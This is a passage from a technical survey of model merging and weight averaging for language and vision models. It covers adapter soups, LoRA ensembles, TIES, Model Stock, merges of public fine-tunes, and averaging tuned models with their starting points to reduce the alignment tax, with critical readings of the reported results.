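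A bottleneck adapter can't be multiplied out in the same way because it contains a nonlinear function. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) shows that placing the hidden units of several adapters side by side gives one wider adapter whose output is exactly the average of theirs. The experiments used image classifiers with one adapter after the encoder. In a language model with adapters in every layer, the wider adapters would still differ from an ensemble, because each layer after the first would receive averaged inputs.

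### One adapter per website

In *AdapterSoup*, Chronopoulou, Peters and colleagues (2023) trained bottleneck adapters for GPT-2 on text from 21 websites in the C4 web collection, including Booking.com, the *Daily Mail* and several scientific publishers. They then averaged adapters to predict text from ten other sites, averaging the down-projection matrices (D) and up-projection matrices (U) separately. They found that this worked poorly unless all the adapters started from the same random seed.

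They compared two ways of choosing adapters for a new site, both of which need about 100 unlabelled samples of its text:

- Sentence similarity converts sentences into vectors and measures how close the new site's sentences are to those of each training site. It adds up to five adapters in order of similarity, as long as the mean cosine similarity exceeds 0.15.
- Clustering sorts text from the training sites into 21 groups and assigns each sample from the new site to the nearest group. It adds up to five adapters whose groups each attract at least 10% of the samples.

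The scores below are perplexities, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. NCBI is a library of biomedical papers.

| Method | Tripadvisor | NCBI | Yelp | Mean of ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no adapter | 40.4 | 20.7 | 36.2 | 27.6 |
| One adapter, chosen by sentence similarity | 37.0 | 18.2 | 49.4 | 25.7 |
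| One adapter, chosen by clustering | 37.7 | 18.2 | 44.3 | 25.1 |
| Average of all 21 adapters | 37.0 | 19.1 | 36.2 | 24.3 |
| Average chosen by sentence similarity | 36.2 | 17.6 | 35.2 | 23.4 |
| Average chosen by clustering | 34.8 | 17.6 | 34.8 | 23.1 |
| Best single adapter for each site (oracle) | 37.0 | 18.2 | 35.9 | 23.6 |
| Clustering average plus the two best adapters (oracle) | 33.4 | 17.6 | 33.4 | 22.7 |

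The oracle rows use adapters chosen by their scores on the new site, so they show what better selection could achieve. The average of adapters chosen by clustering beats the best single adapter on seven of the ten sites and ties it on the other three. Most mergers of fully fine-tuned classifiers had weaker results, often falling short of the best single source.

Chronopoulou and colleagues report means of 24.4 and 24.0 for the two single-adapter rows, but their scores for the individual sites average 25.7 and 25.1. By the recalculated means, the average of all 21 adapters beats a single chosen adapter, although the paper says it is worse than everything except plain GPT-2. The advantage comes almost entirely from Yelp, where both selection rules picked a poor adapter. Without Yelp, the uniform average and the adapter chosen by clustering are about equal.

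### Why unrelated adapters hurt

Individually, the 21 adapters have a mean perplexity of about 27.3 across the new sites, barely better than GPT-2's 27.6, and eight of them are worse than GPT-2. The averaged adapter has a perplexity of 24.3, better than any single adapter used on every site. Averaging seems to cancel much of what is specific to each source while keeping what the sources share.

Including unrelated adapters makes the average worse. On NCBI, the 21 adapters have a mean perplexity of 21.5 when used individually, and averaging their weights lowers this to 19.1. The three science adapters have a mean of 18.6, which averaging lowers to 17.6. The larger set includes adapters such as Booking.com's, which has a perplexity of 30.6 on NCBI, and it gives each science adapter a weight of 1/21 instead of 1/3. Chronopoulou and colleagues suspect interference between unrelated adapters,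 though the smaller weights alone could explain part of the difference.

An adapter's overall performance is a poor predictor of whether including it will improve the average. The Booking.com adapter is the worst of the 21 overall but the best on Tripadvisor. Selection by sentence similarity combined it with an adapter for a business directory, and their average reached 36.2 on Tripadvisor. Selection by clustering added a third adapter, trained on Lonely Planet's travel site, which improved the average to 34.8 even though that adapter alone does no better than GPT-2 on Tripadvisor.

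The researchers also averaged adapters trained on Booking.com alone, trying every set of three from 15 runs. The best single adapter lowered perplexity on Booking.com from GPT-2's 29.7 to 10.2, but raised it on Yelp from 36.2 to 49.4. An average of runs with a learning rate of 0.001 was a much better compromise, scoring 11.5 on Booking.com and 42.5 on Yelp. At a learning rate of 0.007, the average scored 37.7 on Yelp, close to GPT-2, but its 27.7 on Booking.com was barely an improvement. Chronopoulou and colleagues do not give the single adapters' scores at each learning rate, so averaging may not be the only reason for the better compromise.

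They did not compare the averaged adapters with a single ordinary adapter trained on all 21 sites. The closest comparison is with a hierarchical adapter from earlier work, which arranges domains in a tree. It scored 22.3, slightly better than any of the averaged adapters, but they estimate that it needs eight times the training computation and 16 times the computation per input.

Chronopoulou and colleagues caution that their evidence covers only language modelling on C4 domains. They did not test downstream tasks, such as classification or summarisation, or evaluate generated text. A model can get better at predicting a website's style and vocabulary without improving at answering questions about it.

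### Ensembles of low-rank adapters

Adapters also make ensembles of large models more practical. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) trained five LoRA adapters on LLaMA-13B.

| | Full copy of the model | One LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Size on disk | 25 GB | 30 MB |
| Time to load | about 6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Storage for an ensemble of five | 125 GB | 25.15 GB, including the base |

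The saving is in storage and loading, because the ensemble still runs the model once per adapter for every input.

Wang and colleagues tested ensembles on multiple-choice questions and measured both accuracy and expected calibration error. This error is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence and weighted by group size. On data from the training source, ensembling usually improved both measures, but the ensemble could still be severely overconfident. On science and engineering questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, an ensemble trained on only 411 examples got 41% right with a calibration error of 0.40, which implies an average confidence of around 80%.

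To test LoRA ensembles under distribution shift, Wang and colleagues trained on CommonsenseQA and tested on MMLU, and also trained on some MMLU subjects and tested on others. The ensembles assigned higher probability to the correct answers and were better calibrated than single LoRAs. But training on CommonsenseQA made the models forget knowledge they needed for MMLU, and ensembling did not restore it, as one would expect if every member forgets the same things. They show the results under shift only as curves, so it is hard to say how large the gains were.

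The ensemble members differ in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Wang and colleagues found that either difference alone was enough for a useful ensemble, but that data order contributed more. Keeping the members close to the base model, through a strong penalty or very short training, could remove the benefit of ensembling.

Newer methods try to get similar benefits by training only one adapter. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) treat a LoRA of rank r as a sum of r rank-one parts and learn how likely each part is to be switched on. They then average predictions over ten random selections of parts, so each input still requires ten runs of the model.

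Evidence is mixed on how such methods compare with ensembles under distribution shift. *C-LoRA* (2025) trains models on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and tests them on similar questions and on harder chemistry and physics. Deep ensembles were generally more accurate on the new questions, while C-LoRA's single adapter was better calibrated. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that its method had the best accuracy on five of six shifted datasets, and claims that it matches or beats ensembles with a fraction of the resources. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that every method it compared became worse calibrated under a large shift.

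### Summaries in new domains

In *Can Smaller LLMs do better?*, Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes (2025) tested combined adapters on a downstream task, summarisation, which AdapterSoup did not do. They trained adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 14 summarisation datasets from science, medicine, law and news, and tested single and combined adapters on 100 new documents from each field. The table gives ROUGE scores multiplied by 100. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one.

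| New documents | No adapter | Best single adapter | Combination from the same field | Best combination from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 22.7 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 19.7 |
| Medical | 25.8 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 24.2 |
| Legal | 23.6 | 24.1 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| News | 24.9 | 29.8 | 18.7 | 24.4 |

The best single adapter, always from the same field, beat every combination. Only the medical combination beat the model with no adapter. Combining more than two adapters often made the summaries even worse. Expert readers preferred summaries from combinations of other fields' adapters to those of the unadapted model in only 2% to 18% of cases, depending on the field.

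These combinations are harder to get right than AdapterSoup's because most of them mix different types of adapter, such as LoRA and a variant that builds its update differently. Their weights do not correspond to each other the way the weights of adapters from one seed do. The results are weak evidence against averaging matched adapters, but they show that combining whatever adapters are available can be worse than using none.

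### Choosing adapters for each prompt or from a public pool

In *Local Mixtures of Experts*, Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) selected adapters separately for each prompt. They divided a corpus into 100 clusters and trained a LoRA on each. They then averaged the products of the LoRAs' low-rank matrices, giving more weight to LoRAs from clusters closer to the prompt. The table gives perplexity for Llama-3.2-1B.

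| Method | Wikipedia | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.67 | 2.61 |
| One model fine-tuned on the whole corpus | 7.85 | 2.58 |
| Closest LoRA | 7.67 | 2.55 |
| Weighted average of ten LoRAs | 7.51 | 2.49 |
| Ensemble of ten LoRAs | 7.51 | 2.46 |

Weight averaging matched the ensemble on Wikipedia and came close on code. Merging ten LoRAs took about 115 milliseconds per prompt, roughly the time to generate 20 tokens, whereas the ensemble takes extra time for every token. In a version with 1,000 clusters, weighting the LoRAs equally removed all the benefit of using more than one on Wikipedia.

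The test text came from the same corpora as the training text, so these results concern better specialisation more than unseen domains. Bertolissi and colleagues also trained separate LoRAs for MMLU questions, but averaging 15 of these LoRAs raised MMLU accuracy only from 48.1% to 49.0%. *LiST* (2026) reports gains on unseen domains from choosing and weighting adapters for each input, but its models process images as well as text.

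Public adapters are a harder pool to choose from. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 user-uploaded LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tested combinations of them on 62 tasks. The base model averaged 46.7%, and plain averages of 30 random LoRAs reached 49.6%. Using 100 labelled examples per task to choose the LoRAs and tune their weights raised the score to 65.2%. Training a new LoRA on the same examples scored slightly higher, at 65.7%.

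Adding this new LoRA to the merge raised the score to 67.5%, but replacing all the public LoRAs with random numbers still gave 67.2%. Most of the remaining gain therefore did not come from knowledge in the public adapters. Liu and colleagues suggest that merging acts as regularisation, which limits overfitting.

Closely related adapters did transfer useful knowledge. When Liu and colleagues replaced the public pool with LoRAs they had trained on the other test tasks, merging worked consistently better. As they removed the most helpful LoRAs, the gain shrank until the remaining ones were no more useful than random numbers.

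## Merging task-specific models for tasks none was trained on

In most of the experiments so far, the task stayed the same but the text came from an unfamiliar source or language. A held-out task is one that none of the models being merged was trained on. Researchers call the tasks those models were trained on "held-in".

### How a new task differs from a new text source

When text comes from a new source, the rule that links a text to its correct output stays the same. A new task changes that rule. For the same film review, the correct output might be the label "positive", a one-sentence summary or the director's name, depending on the task. A sentiment classifier with a fixed head can only produce the sentiment label.

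Models that read instructions can attempt all of these. If the instruction counts as part of the input, the model computes a single function from instruction and text to answer, and a held-out task is a distribution shift because its inputs are unlike those in the fine-tuning data. This shift is closer to what Ramé and colleagues call diversity shift than to what they call correlation shift, because the correct answers to the old inputs have not changed. Their theory would predict that averaging helps, though it assumes that the averaged models all come from one training recipe.

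The size of the shift varies greatly between held-out tasks. In *MIN-Merging*, Liang (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on single GLUE tasks and tested each model on the others. The MNLI model scored 71.5% on RTE, which also concerns entailment, while the model trained on RTE scored 77.3%. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the MNLI model scored 33.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have kept using MNLI's three labels.

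A held-out task has no in-distribution score, so researchers compare the merged model with the base model and with a multitask model trained on all the held-in tasks.

### Task arithmetic

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced adding task vectors to a base model's weights, which is meant to give the model a skill, and subtracting them, which is meant to remove one. Combining several skills uses the merge formula given earlier, where λ scales the sum of the task vectors.

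Suppose fine-tuning changed one weight by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.3 in three models. The changes sum to 0.7, so adding the full sum (λ = 1) moves the weight further than fine-tuning did in any of the models. Setting λ = 1/3 gives the mean change, 0.23, and λ = 0.4, a commonly recommended value, gives 0.28.

### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, argue that averaging loses information in two ways. Small, unimportant changes from some models dilute an important change from another, and changes of opposite sign cancel. Their method has three steps:

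1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest changes by absolute size (20% of them in the standard recipe) and set the rest to zero. When the researchers did this to eleven task-specific models, average performance hardly changed.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. **Merge.** Average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign, multiply the result by λ and add it to the base weight.

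If trimming keeps all three changes in the example, the positive ones total 1.0 and the negative one 0.3. TIES elects the positive sign and averages +0.6 and +0.4 to get +0.5, more than twice the plain mean. Trimming matters more when only one model has a large change. Changes of +0.6, +0.02 and −0.01 have a mean of 0.20, but TIES drops the two small ones and keeps the full 0.6.

The model that loses the sign election is worse off under TIES than under plain averaging. With λ = 1, TIES leaves the weight 0.8 away from the third model's value, compared with 0.53 for the plain mean. A developer can measure whether this trade is worthwhile on held-in tasks, but for a held-out task it depends on whether that task has more in common with the majority.

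Sign conflicts also occurred between models trained on the same task, so some must come from randomness in training. Resolving those conflicts should not require sacrificing performance on any task.

### Model Stock

Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, set out to get the benefits of a model soup from as few as two fine-tuned models. They tested the method on CLIP, in distribution and under shift. It first averages the N fine-tuned models and then moves the average back towards the base:

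θ = t·θ_avg + (1−t)·θ₀, with t = N·cos φ / (1 + (N−1)·cos φ),

where φ is the mean angle between the task vectors, measured separately in each layer.

This formula follows from a simple model of fine-tuning in which each task vector is the sum of a shared part, with squared length m, and a random deviation, with squared length s. The deviations are at right angles to the shared part and to each other, so cos φ = m/(m+s). Averaging N models leaves the shared part unchanged and reduces the squared length of the deviation to s/N. The point closest to the shared part on the line from the base to the average is at t = m/(m + s/N), which is the same formula written in terms of m and s.

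For two models whose task vectors are 60 degrees apart, t is 2/3. For twelve models with nearly unrelated task vectors, such as cos φ = 0.02, t is only 0.20, so the merged model stays close to the base. Staying close has some appeal for held-out tasks, since a change shared by all the task vectors is probably more useful elsewhere than a change found in only one.

### Held-out tasks with T5 and PaLM-2

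Yadav, Tam and colleagues merged T5 models fine-tuned for different tasks. On held-out tasks, TIES beat the best of the other merging rules by 1.0 point with T5-base and 4.4 points with T5-large. Its rivals included plain averaging, task arithmetic, RegMean and Fisher averaging. These margins rank the merging rules but do not show how a merge compares with the base or a multitask model. The held-in scores do include a multitask model:

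| Method | T5-base | T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 82.8 | 88.8 |
| Multitask model | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned on validation data | 73.2 | 73.3 |
| TIES, tuned on validation data | 73.9 | 76.9 |
| TIES, fixed settings | 69.7 | 74.4 |

Even tuned TIES merges scored about 10 points below the multitask models. On held-in tasks, TIES beat the next-best rule by 0.7 points for T5-base and 3.6 for T5-large, and its lead was slightly larger on held-out tasks. But the lead depends partly on tuning. With fixed settings, TIES scored 3.5 points lower than task arithmetic on T5-base.

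Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, using Google's PaLM-2 models with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters. They used two starting points at each size, the pre-trained model and a version they had fine-tuned to follow written instructions for many tasks (instruction tuning). They excluded the experiment's own tasks from the instruction-tuning data.

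From each starting point, the researchers fine-tuned eight expert models: three for different kinds of question answering and one each for sentiment, topic classification, summarisation, paraphrase detection and turning structured data into text. They merged two, four, six or eight experts by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES or a combination of DARE and TIES. Three random choices of experts per setting gave 384 merges in total. The held-out tasks were sentence completion, natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses.

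Yadav, Vu and colleagues report that merging consistently improved performance on held-out tasks. When the experts were fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned model, performance rose steadily as more of them were merged, and merges of eight large experts often did better than the multitask model. Merges of experts fine-tuned from a pre-trained model did worse throughout. Larger models were easier to merge, including in greater numbers, and at the largest sizes the four merging rules gave similar results.

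This is the strongest evidence for merging on held-out tasks, but the comparison with multitask training is narrow. Each starting model had only eight experts, so all three random choices of eight contained the same ones, and the result for eight experts comes from one set of training tasks and one set of held-out tasks.

It helps if the base model can already attempt the new task, as with interpolation between CLIP and its fine-tuned version. Instruction tuning trains a model to handle unfamiliar instructions. The merged model can inherit this ability from an instruction-tuned base if averaging undoes enough of the weakening caused by each expert's narrow training.

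### Public fine-tunes of Llama 3 and Qwen3

Developers who merge models from public repositories rarely have a matched set of experts. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, collected twelve public fine-tunes for each of four base models. The collections include models for finance, Italian, theorem proving and evaluating offers on the television programme *Shark Tank*, as well as several whose makers had suppressed refusals. The Llama base models were instruction-tuned versions.

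The researchers merged random subsets of 2 to 10 fine-tunes, 15 subsets of each size, and also merged all twelve. They measured average accuracy on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reasoning. They tested task arithmetic, TIES, Model Stock, Subspace Boosting, and TSV and Iso-C, which had improved on zero-shot CLIP in the image experiments. Subspace Boosting is applied on top of another merging rule and strengthens the weaker directions in the merged weight change so that a few strong ones do not dominate.

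The table gives the base model's accuracy, then the change in percentage points from merging all twelve fine-tunes.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (%) | 50.3 | 56.9 | 55.3 | 58.8 |
| Mean of the single fine-tunes | −0.85 | −1.28 | −1.34 | −0.97 |
| Task arithmetic | +0.89 | +1.56 | +0.88 | +0.74 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | +1.22 | +1.83 | +0.61 | +0.60 |
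| TIES | +0.27 | +0.08 | +0.24 | −0.08 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.26 | +0.20 | +0.23 | +0.73 |
| Model Stock | +0.09 | +0.36 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| TSV | −0.33 | −3.79 | −2.04 | −3.28 |
| Iso-C | −2.48 | −8.84 | −6.95 | −3.16 |

Three-quarters of the individual fine-tunes were less accurate than their base model, but averaging the changes from several fine-tunes with task arithmetic improved accuracy. The mean gain was about zero with two fine-tunes, 0.50 points with four and 1.02 with all twelve. Every merge of six or more was more accurate than the base model. The larger merges are not independent tests, though, because any two sets of ten from the same twelve share at least eight models. Adding Subspace Boosting gave similar gains with twelve fine-tunes but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on average with two.

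Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four base models, but their figures for Qwen3 4B are inconsistent, which makes this result doubtful. They list 54.5% as the best score of any Qwen3 4B fine-tune, yet say that a quarter of these fine-tunes beat the base model's 55.3%. The merge's reported 1.72-point lead over the best fine-tune is therefore too large. The gains over the base models do not depend on this comparison.

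### When task arithmetic is a plain average

Hitit and colleagues' formula for task arithmetic adds the task vectors at full strength (λ = 1), a setting that badly damaged CLIP on DomainNet. But the merging software they used divides the sum by the number of models, as they explain in an appendix, so the merge is the plain average of the fine-tuned weights. The study's main finding is therefore that plain averaging worked and the more elaborate rules mostly did not. When the researchers turned off the division, accuracy fell quickly as they increased λ.

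The task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, which helps to explain the difference. If twelve such vectors each have length d, their sum has length √12·d, or about 3.5d, while their average has length d/√12, or about 0.29d. The averaged model is therefore closer to the base model than any of the fine-tunes are, and the summed model is much further away. With averaging, accuracy changed little for λ from 0.1 to 1.9, or distances of up to 0.55d from the base model, but dropped sharply at λ = 10, a distance of 2.9d.

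The same geometry limits Model Stock, which shrinks the already short average further when the task vectors are unrelated. TIES has the opposite problem because it keeps large changes and discards opposing ones, so less cancels out. Its accuracy fell as λ rose, so Hitit and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which left the merged models close to the base. They chose such settings using the same benchmarks as the main results, so a lack of tuning does not explain the weak results for TIES.

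TSV and Iso-C moved the models furthest, often several times as far as the other rules. When the fine-tunes are unrelated, many of the weaker directions in the combined change may be noise, and Iso-C would amplify that noise by giving all directions equal strength.

### Why curated experts and public checkpoints give different answers

Yadav, Vu and colleagues trained each PaLM-2 expert on a well-defined task, and all the tasks came from one collection of datasets rewritten as instructions. An expert could therefore learn something about answering such instructions that also helped with held-out tasks. A public fine-tune that evaluates *Shark Tank* offers is less likely to help with science questions. The developers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 had also already instruction-tuned them extensively, which leaves less room for another fine-tune to improve general ability.

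Hitit and colleagues blame conflicts between fine-tunes that have no clear division of roles. To test this, they chose three mathematics models and three medical models for each of two Qwen3 sizes. Merging all six gave nearly the same scores in each subject as merging only that subject's three models, which suggests that mathematics and medicine interfere little. But the scores could also be similar because both merges stayed close to the base model, with the experts contributing almost nothing. The tests also covered the experts' own subjects, so they provide little evidence about held-out tasks.

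Both studies found that elaborate merging rules do little better than averaging in larger models. Gains of a point or two from merging unrelated fine-tunes may not require knowledge transfer between tasks, since random numbers worked almost as well as public LoRAs in Liu, Je and colleagues' tuned merges.

### Keeping only the components a task uses

TIES trims changes one weight at a time, according to their size. *CASS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead groups the changes by hidden neuron or attention head (a unit that moves information between words) and keeps or discards each group as a whole. It scores the neurons and heads by running each fine-tuned model on a few unlabelled examples of that model's task. A neuron's score measures how much it adds to the layer's output, calculated as its average absolute activation multiplied by the length of its output weight vector. An attention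 head's score measures how much more it contributes on this task than on the average task.

CASS-Merging keeps each task vector only for the highest-scoring components and resets the rest to the base model's weights. Any merging rule can then combine the filtered vectors. Eight examples per task were enough in the image experiments. CASS-Tuning instead uses the base model to choose the components before fine-tuning, then trains only those.

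Li and colleagues merged CLIP models for 12 image tasks and tested the merged models on 8 others. They also merged Qwen2.5 models for mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety, and tested them on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. All the merges in the table use task arithmetic.

| Model and test | No filter (%) | CASS-Merging (%) | CASS-Tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, held-in tasks | 66.3 | 71.5 | – |
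| CLIP ViT-B/32, held-out tasks | 57.0 | 58.8 | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, held-in tasks | 71.1 | 78.0 | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, held-out tasks | 57.6 | 59.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MMLU | 42.5 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 45.3 | 45.6 | 46.0 |

On images, the gains on held-out tasks were about a third of those on held-in tasks. The CLIP soups showed the opposite pattern, with larger gains under distribution shift. Some held-out tasks also closely resembled held-in ones. For example, one of the merged models was for handwritten digits, and a held-out task used handwritten letters.

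The gains on MMLU range from 0.3 to 1.4 points. Li and colleagues report them as relative increases of up to 3.2%, which makes them look larger. All the experiments used a single random seed. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the 0.3-point gain could easily be noise.

The out-of-distribution results compare CASS only with unfiltered task arithmetic and omit scores for the unmerged base models. CLIP can attempt all eight held-out image tasks without fine-tuning, and merging can make it perform worse, as several merging rules did on DomainNet. CASS may therefore have repaired some of the damage from merging without improving on the original model. The merged Qwen models had little improvement to transfer, even on held-in tasks. On a scale where the separate experts score 1, the 0.5B base model scored 0.720, the unfiltered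 merge 0.743 and CASS-Merging 0.776.

### Whether MMLU measures a shift

Li and colleagues describe MMLU as an out-of-distribution test, and Liang calls it out-of-domain. Liang also uses it for a different purpose, to check that a merged model keeps the pre-trained model's general abilities. The exam questions differ from the data used to fine-tune the experts, but the base model acquired most of the relevant knowledge in pre-training, so for merged models MMLU is mainly a test of forgetting.

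A merge with λ = 0 is identical to the base model, so it matches the base's MMLU score without gaining anything from the experts. Any method that reduces the changes to the base, as CASS does by resetting most of the network's components, can likewise look more robust than one that makes larger changes. The results from Hitit and colleagues are consistent with this, since TSV and Iso-C, which moved the weights furthest, lost accuracy on knowledge tests such as MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

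A broad benchmark can provide evidence of transfer if the merged model beats its base and none of the component models trained on similar questions. The averages of public fine-tunes beat their bases, but their components sometimes trained on similar questions. For example, one of the Qwen3 4B fine-tunes has "medmcqa" in its name, and MedMCQA is among the 16 benchmarks. Yadav, Vu and colleagues controlled this better by choosing the experts' training tasks themselves and keeping the experiment's tasks out of instruction tuning, though PaLM-2 may still have seen similar examples in pre-training.

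## Averaging an instruction-tuned model with the model it started from

Tuning a general model on instructions, human preferences or a single task can lower its scores on everything else. Developers usually still have the weights from before tuning, so they can interpolate between the two models, as researchers did with CLIP:

θ(α) = (1−α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₀ is the starting model and θ₁ the tuned one. The starting model need not be the pre-trained one. It may already follow instructions, or it may be an early checkpoint from the same run.

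### The curve between the two models

Suppose the starting model scores 40 on the target task and 70 on general benchmarks, while the tuned model scores 60 on both. As α rises from 0 to 1, the averaged model's scores trace a curve between these two points. Averaging is useful only if the curve bows above the straight line connecting them, because a developer could reach any point on that line by sending each prompt to one of the two models at random.

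The averaged model should score above the straight line between the two models. Tuning stops near the best target score, so a small step back towards the starting model lowers that score only slightly. The general score is not at its best there, so the same step raises it immediately. If each score falls with the square of the distance from the model that scores best on it, the halfway mix loses only a quarter of the difference between the two models on each score. In the example, it scores 55 and 67.5, compared with 50 and 65 on the straight line.

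The general score in this example never exceeds 70, because averaging only recovers what tuning removed. The averaged model can beat the starting model only if tuning taught something useful for the general tests, or if the two models make different errors that averaging can cancel. A claim that averaging adds new robustness therefore needs a comparison with both the starting model and the tuned one.

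### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. Researchers call the resulting loss of other abilities the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss on OpenLLaMA-3B and tested ways to reduce it.

The researchers first tuned the model on ShareGPT conversations to follow instructions, producing θ₀. They then trained θ₀ for helpfulness and harmlessness, mainly by rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest reward for each prompt. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common sense and exam questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA) rose at first and then fell.

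Lin and colleagues compared averaging with alternatives including stopping early, training only low-rank updates, and penalising changes to the model's weights or outputs. Every method gave up some reward to preserve the model's other abilities, but averaging offered a better tradeoff than nearly all of them. It also beat the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The comparisons are shown as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

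The strongest alternative to averaging was replay, which mixes pre-training text into RLHF. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. The replayed text was about 1.6 billion tokens from a pre-training set of 1.2 trillion, so it may have included little text relevant to many abilities.

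### Different ratios for different layers

To explain why averaging works, Lin and colleagues extend the voting model from *Spurious Feature Diversification*, the earlier study of image classifiers. Suppose a model uses n features, each of which fails with probability p. Its accuracy is F((1−p)√n), where F is an increasing function. If two models use n features each, share n₀ of them and have the same set of labels, their average has an accuracy of

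F((1−p)·√2·n / √(n+n₀)).

Averaging raises the quantity inside F by 41% when the two models share no features, by 15% when they share half, and not at all when they share all of them. If the two tasks have no labels in common, averaging brings no gain, because one model's features do not help with the other's task. Lin and colleagues argue that averaging should help most in a network's early layers, which represent words, because tasks have more in common there.

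They tested this by dividing OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaging one block at a time. Averaging only the earliest block improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The pattern also held for models trained with PPO and with DPO, a method that learns directly from preference data.

Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) gives each block of layers its own mixing ratio while keeping the mean of the ratios fixed. It chooses the ratios that maximize the probability the averaged model assigns to a set of about 2,000 high-reward answers generated by the tuned model, so it needs no data for the abilities it is meant to preserve. Three blocks worked better than six or nine, probably because more ratios allowed the method to overfit the reward.

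The researchers then applied HMA to two public chat models, using one fixed mean ratio. The win rate is the share of a model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday instructions.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading, F1 | Common sense (%) | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| with HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
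| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| with HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose slightly. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the larger gain in win rate amounts to about ten answers. The GPT-4 comparison leaves out plain averaging, so it does not show whether the separate ratios mattered. The starting models' scores are also missing, so we can't tell whether the benchmark gains are recovered or new ability.

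Tuning on one narrow task can lower performance on other tasks far more than RLHF did here. In *LM-Cocktail* (2023), a model tuned on AG News, a news classification task, scored 94.45 on that task but averaged 40.44 over 30 tasks. Two merged versions scored 94.46 and 94.41 on AG News and averaged 49.28 and 49.86 over the 30 tasks.

### A soup from one fine-tuned model

HMA varies the mixing ratio between blocks of layers. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, vary it within each weight matrix. Their method, MonoSoup, needs the starting model and one fine-tuned model but no data:

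1. Subtract the starting weights from the tuned weights to get the change ΔW.
2. Use singular value decomposition to split ΔW into separate directions, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … (the singular values).
3. Put the k strongest directions in one part and the rest in another. The method sets k from exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. If one direction dominates, k is close to 1. If all are equally strong, k includes them all.
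4. Multiply the weak part by λ = ρ + (1−ρ)c and the strong part by 1−λ, then add both to the starting weights. Here ρ = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)², and c is the size of the weak part divided by the size of ΔW.

Suppose the strongest direction has a singular value of 5 and the first direction in the weak part has a value of 1, so ρ is 0.04. If the weak part holds 4% of the squared size of ΔW, c is 0.2, and MonoSoup keeps 23% of the weak part and 77% of the strong part. If the weak part holds 25%, c is 0.5, and MonoSoup keeps 52% of the weak part and 48% of the strong part, which is almost the same as an equal mix of the two models. The two shares always add up to 100%, so MonoSoup interpolates towards the starting model.

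#### Results on CLIP

MonoSoup was applied to 70 CLIP models from the original soups experiment and improved accuracy under shift for all of them. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 42.8% for the model that did worst under shift, but only from 50.7% to 50.9% for the best.

Plain interpolation slightly outperformed MonoSoup under shift on all four models that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report in detail, reaching 45.2% for the worst one. Much of MonoSoup's benefit under shift may therefore come from moving back towards the starting model. However, the researchers chose the mixing coefficient for interpolation using the shifted test sets, and interpolation scored lower than MonoSoup on ImageNet for three of the four models.

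Removing the weak directions altogether lowered accuracy on ImageNet and under distribution shift, even when the remaining strong directions accounted for 95% of the squared size of the change. Small changes evidently matter here, although trimming them did little harm in the TIES experiments.

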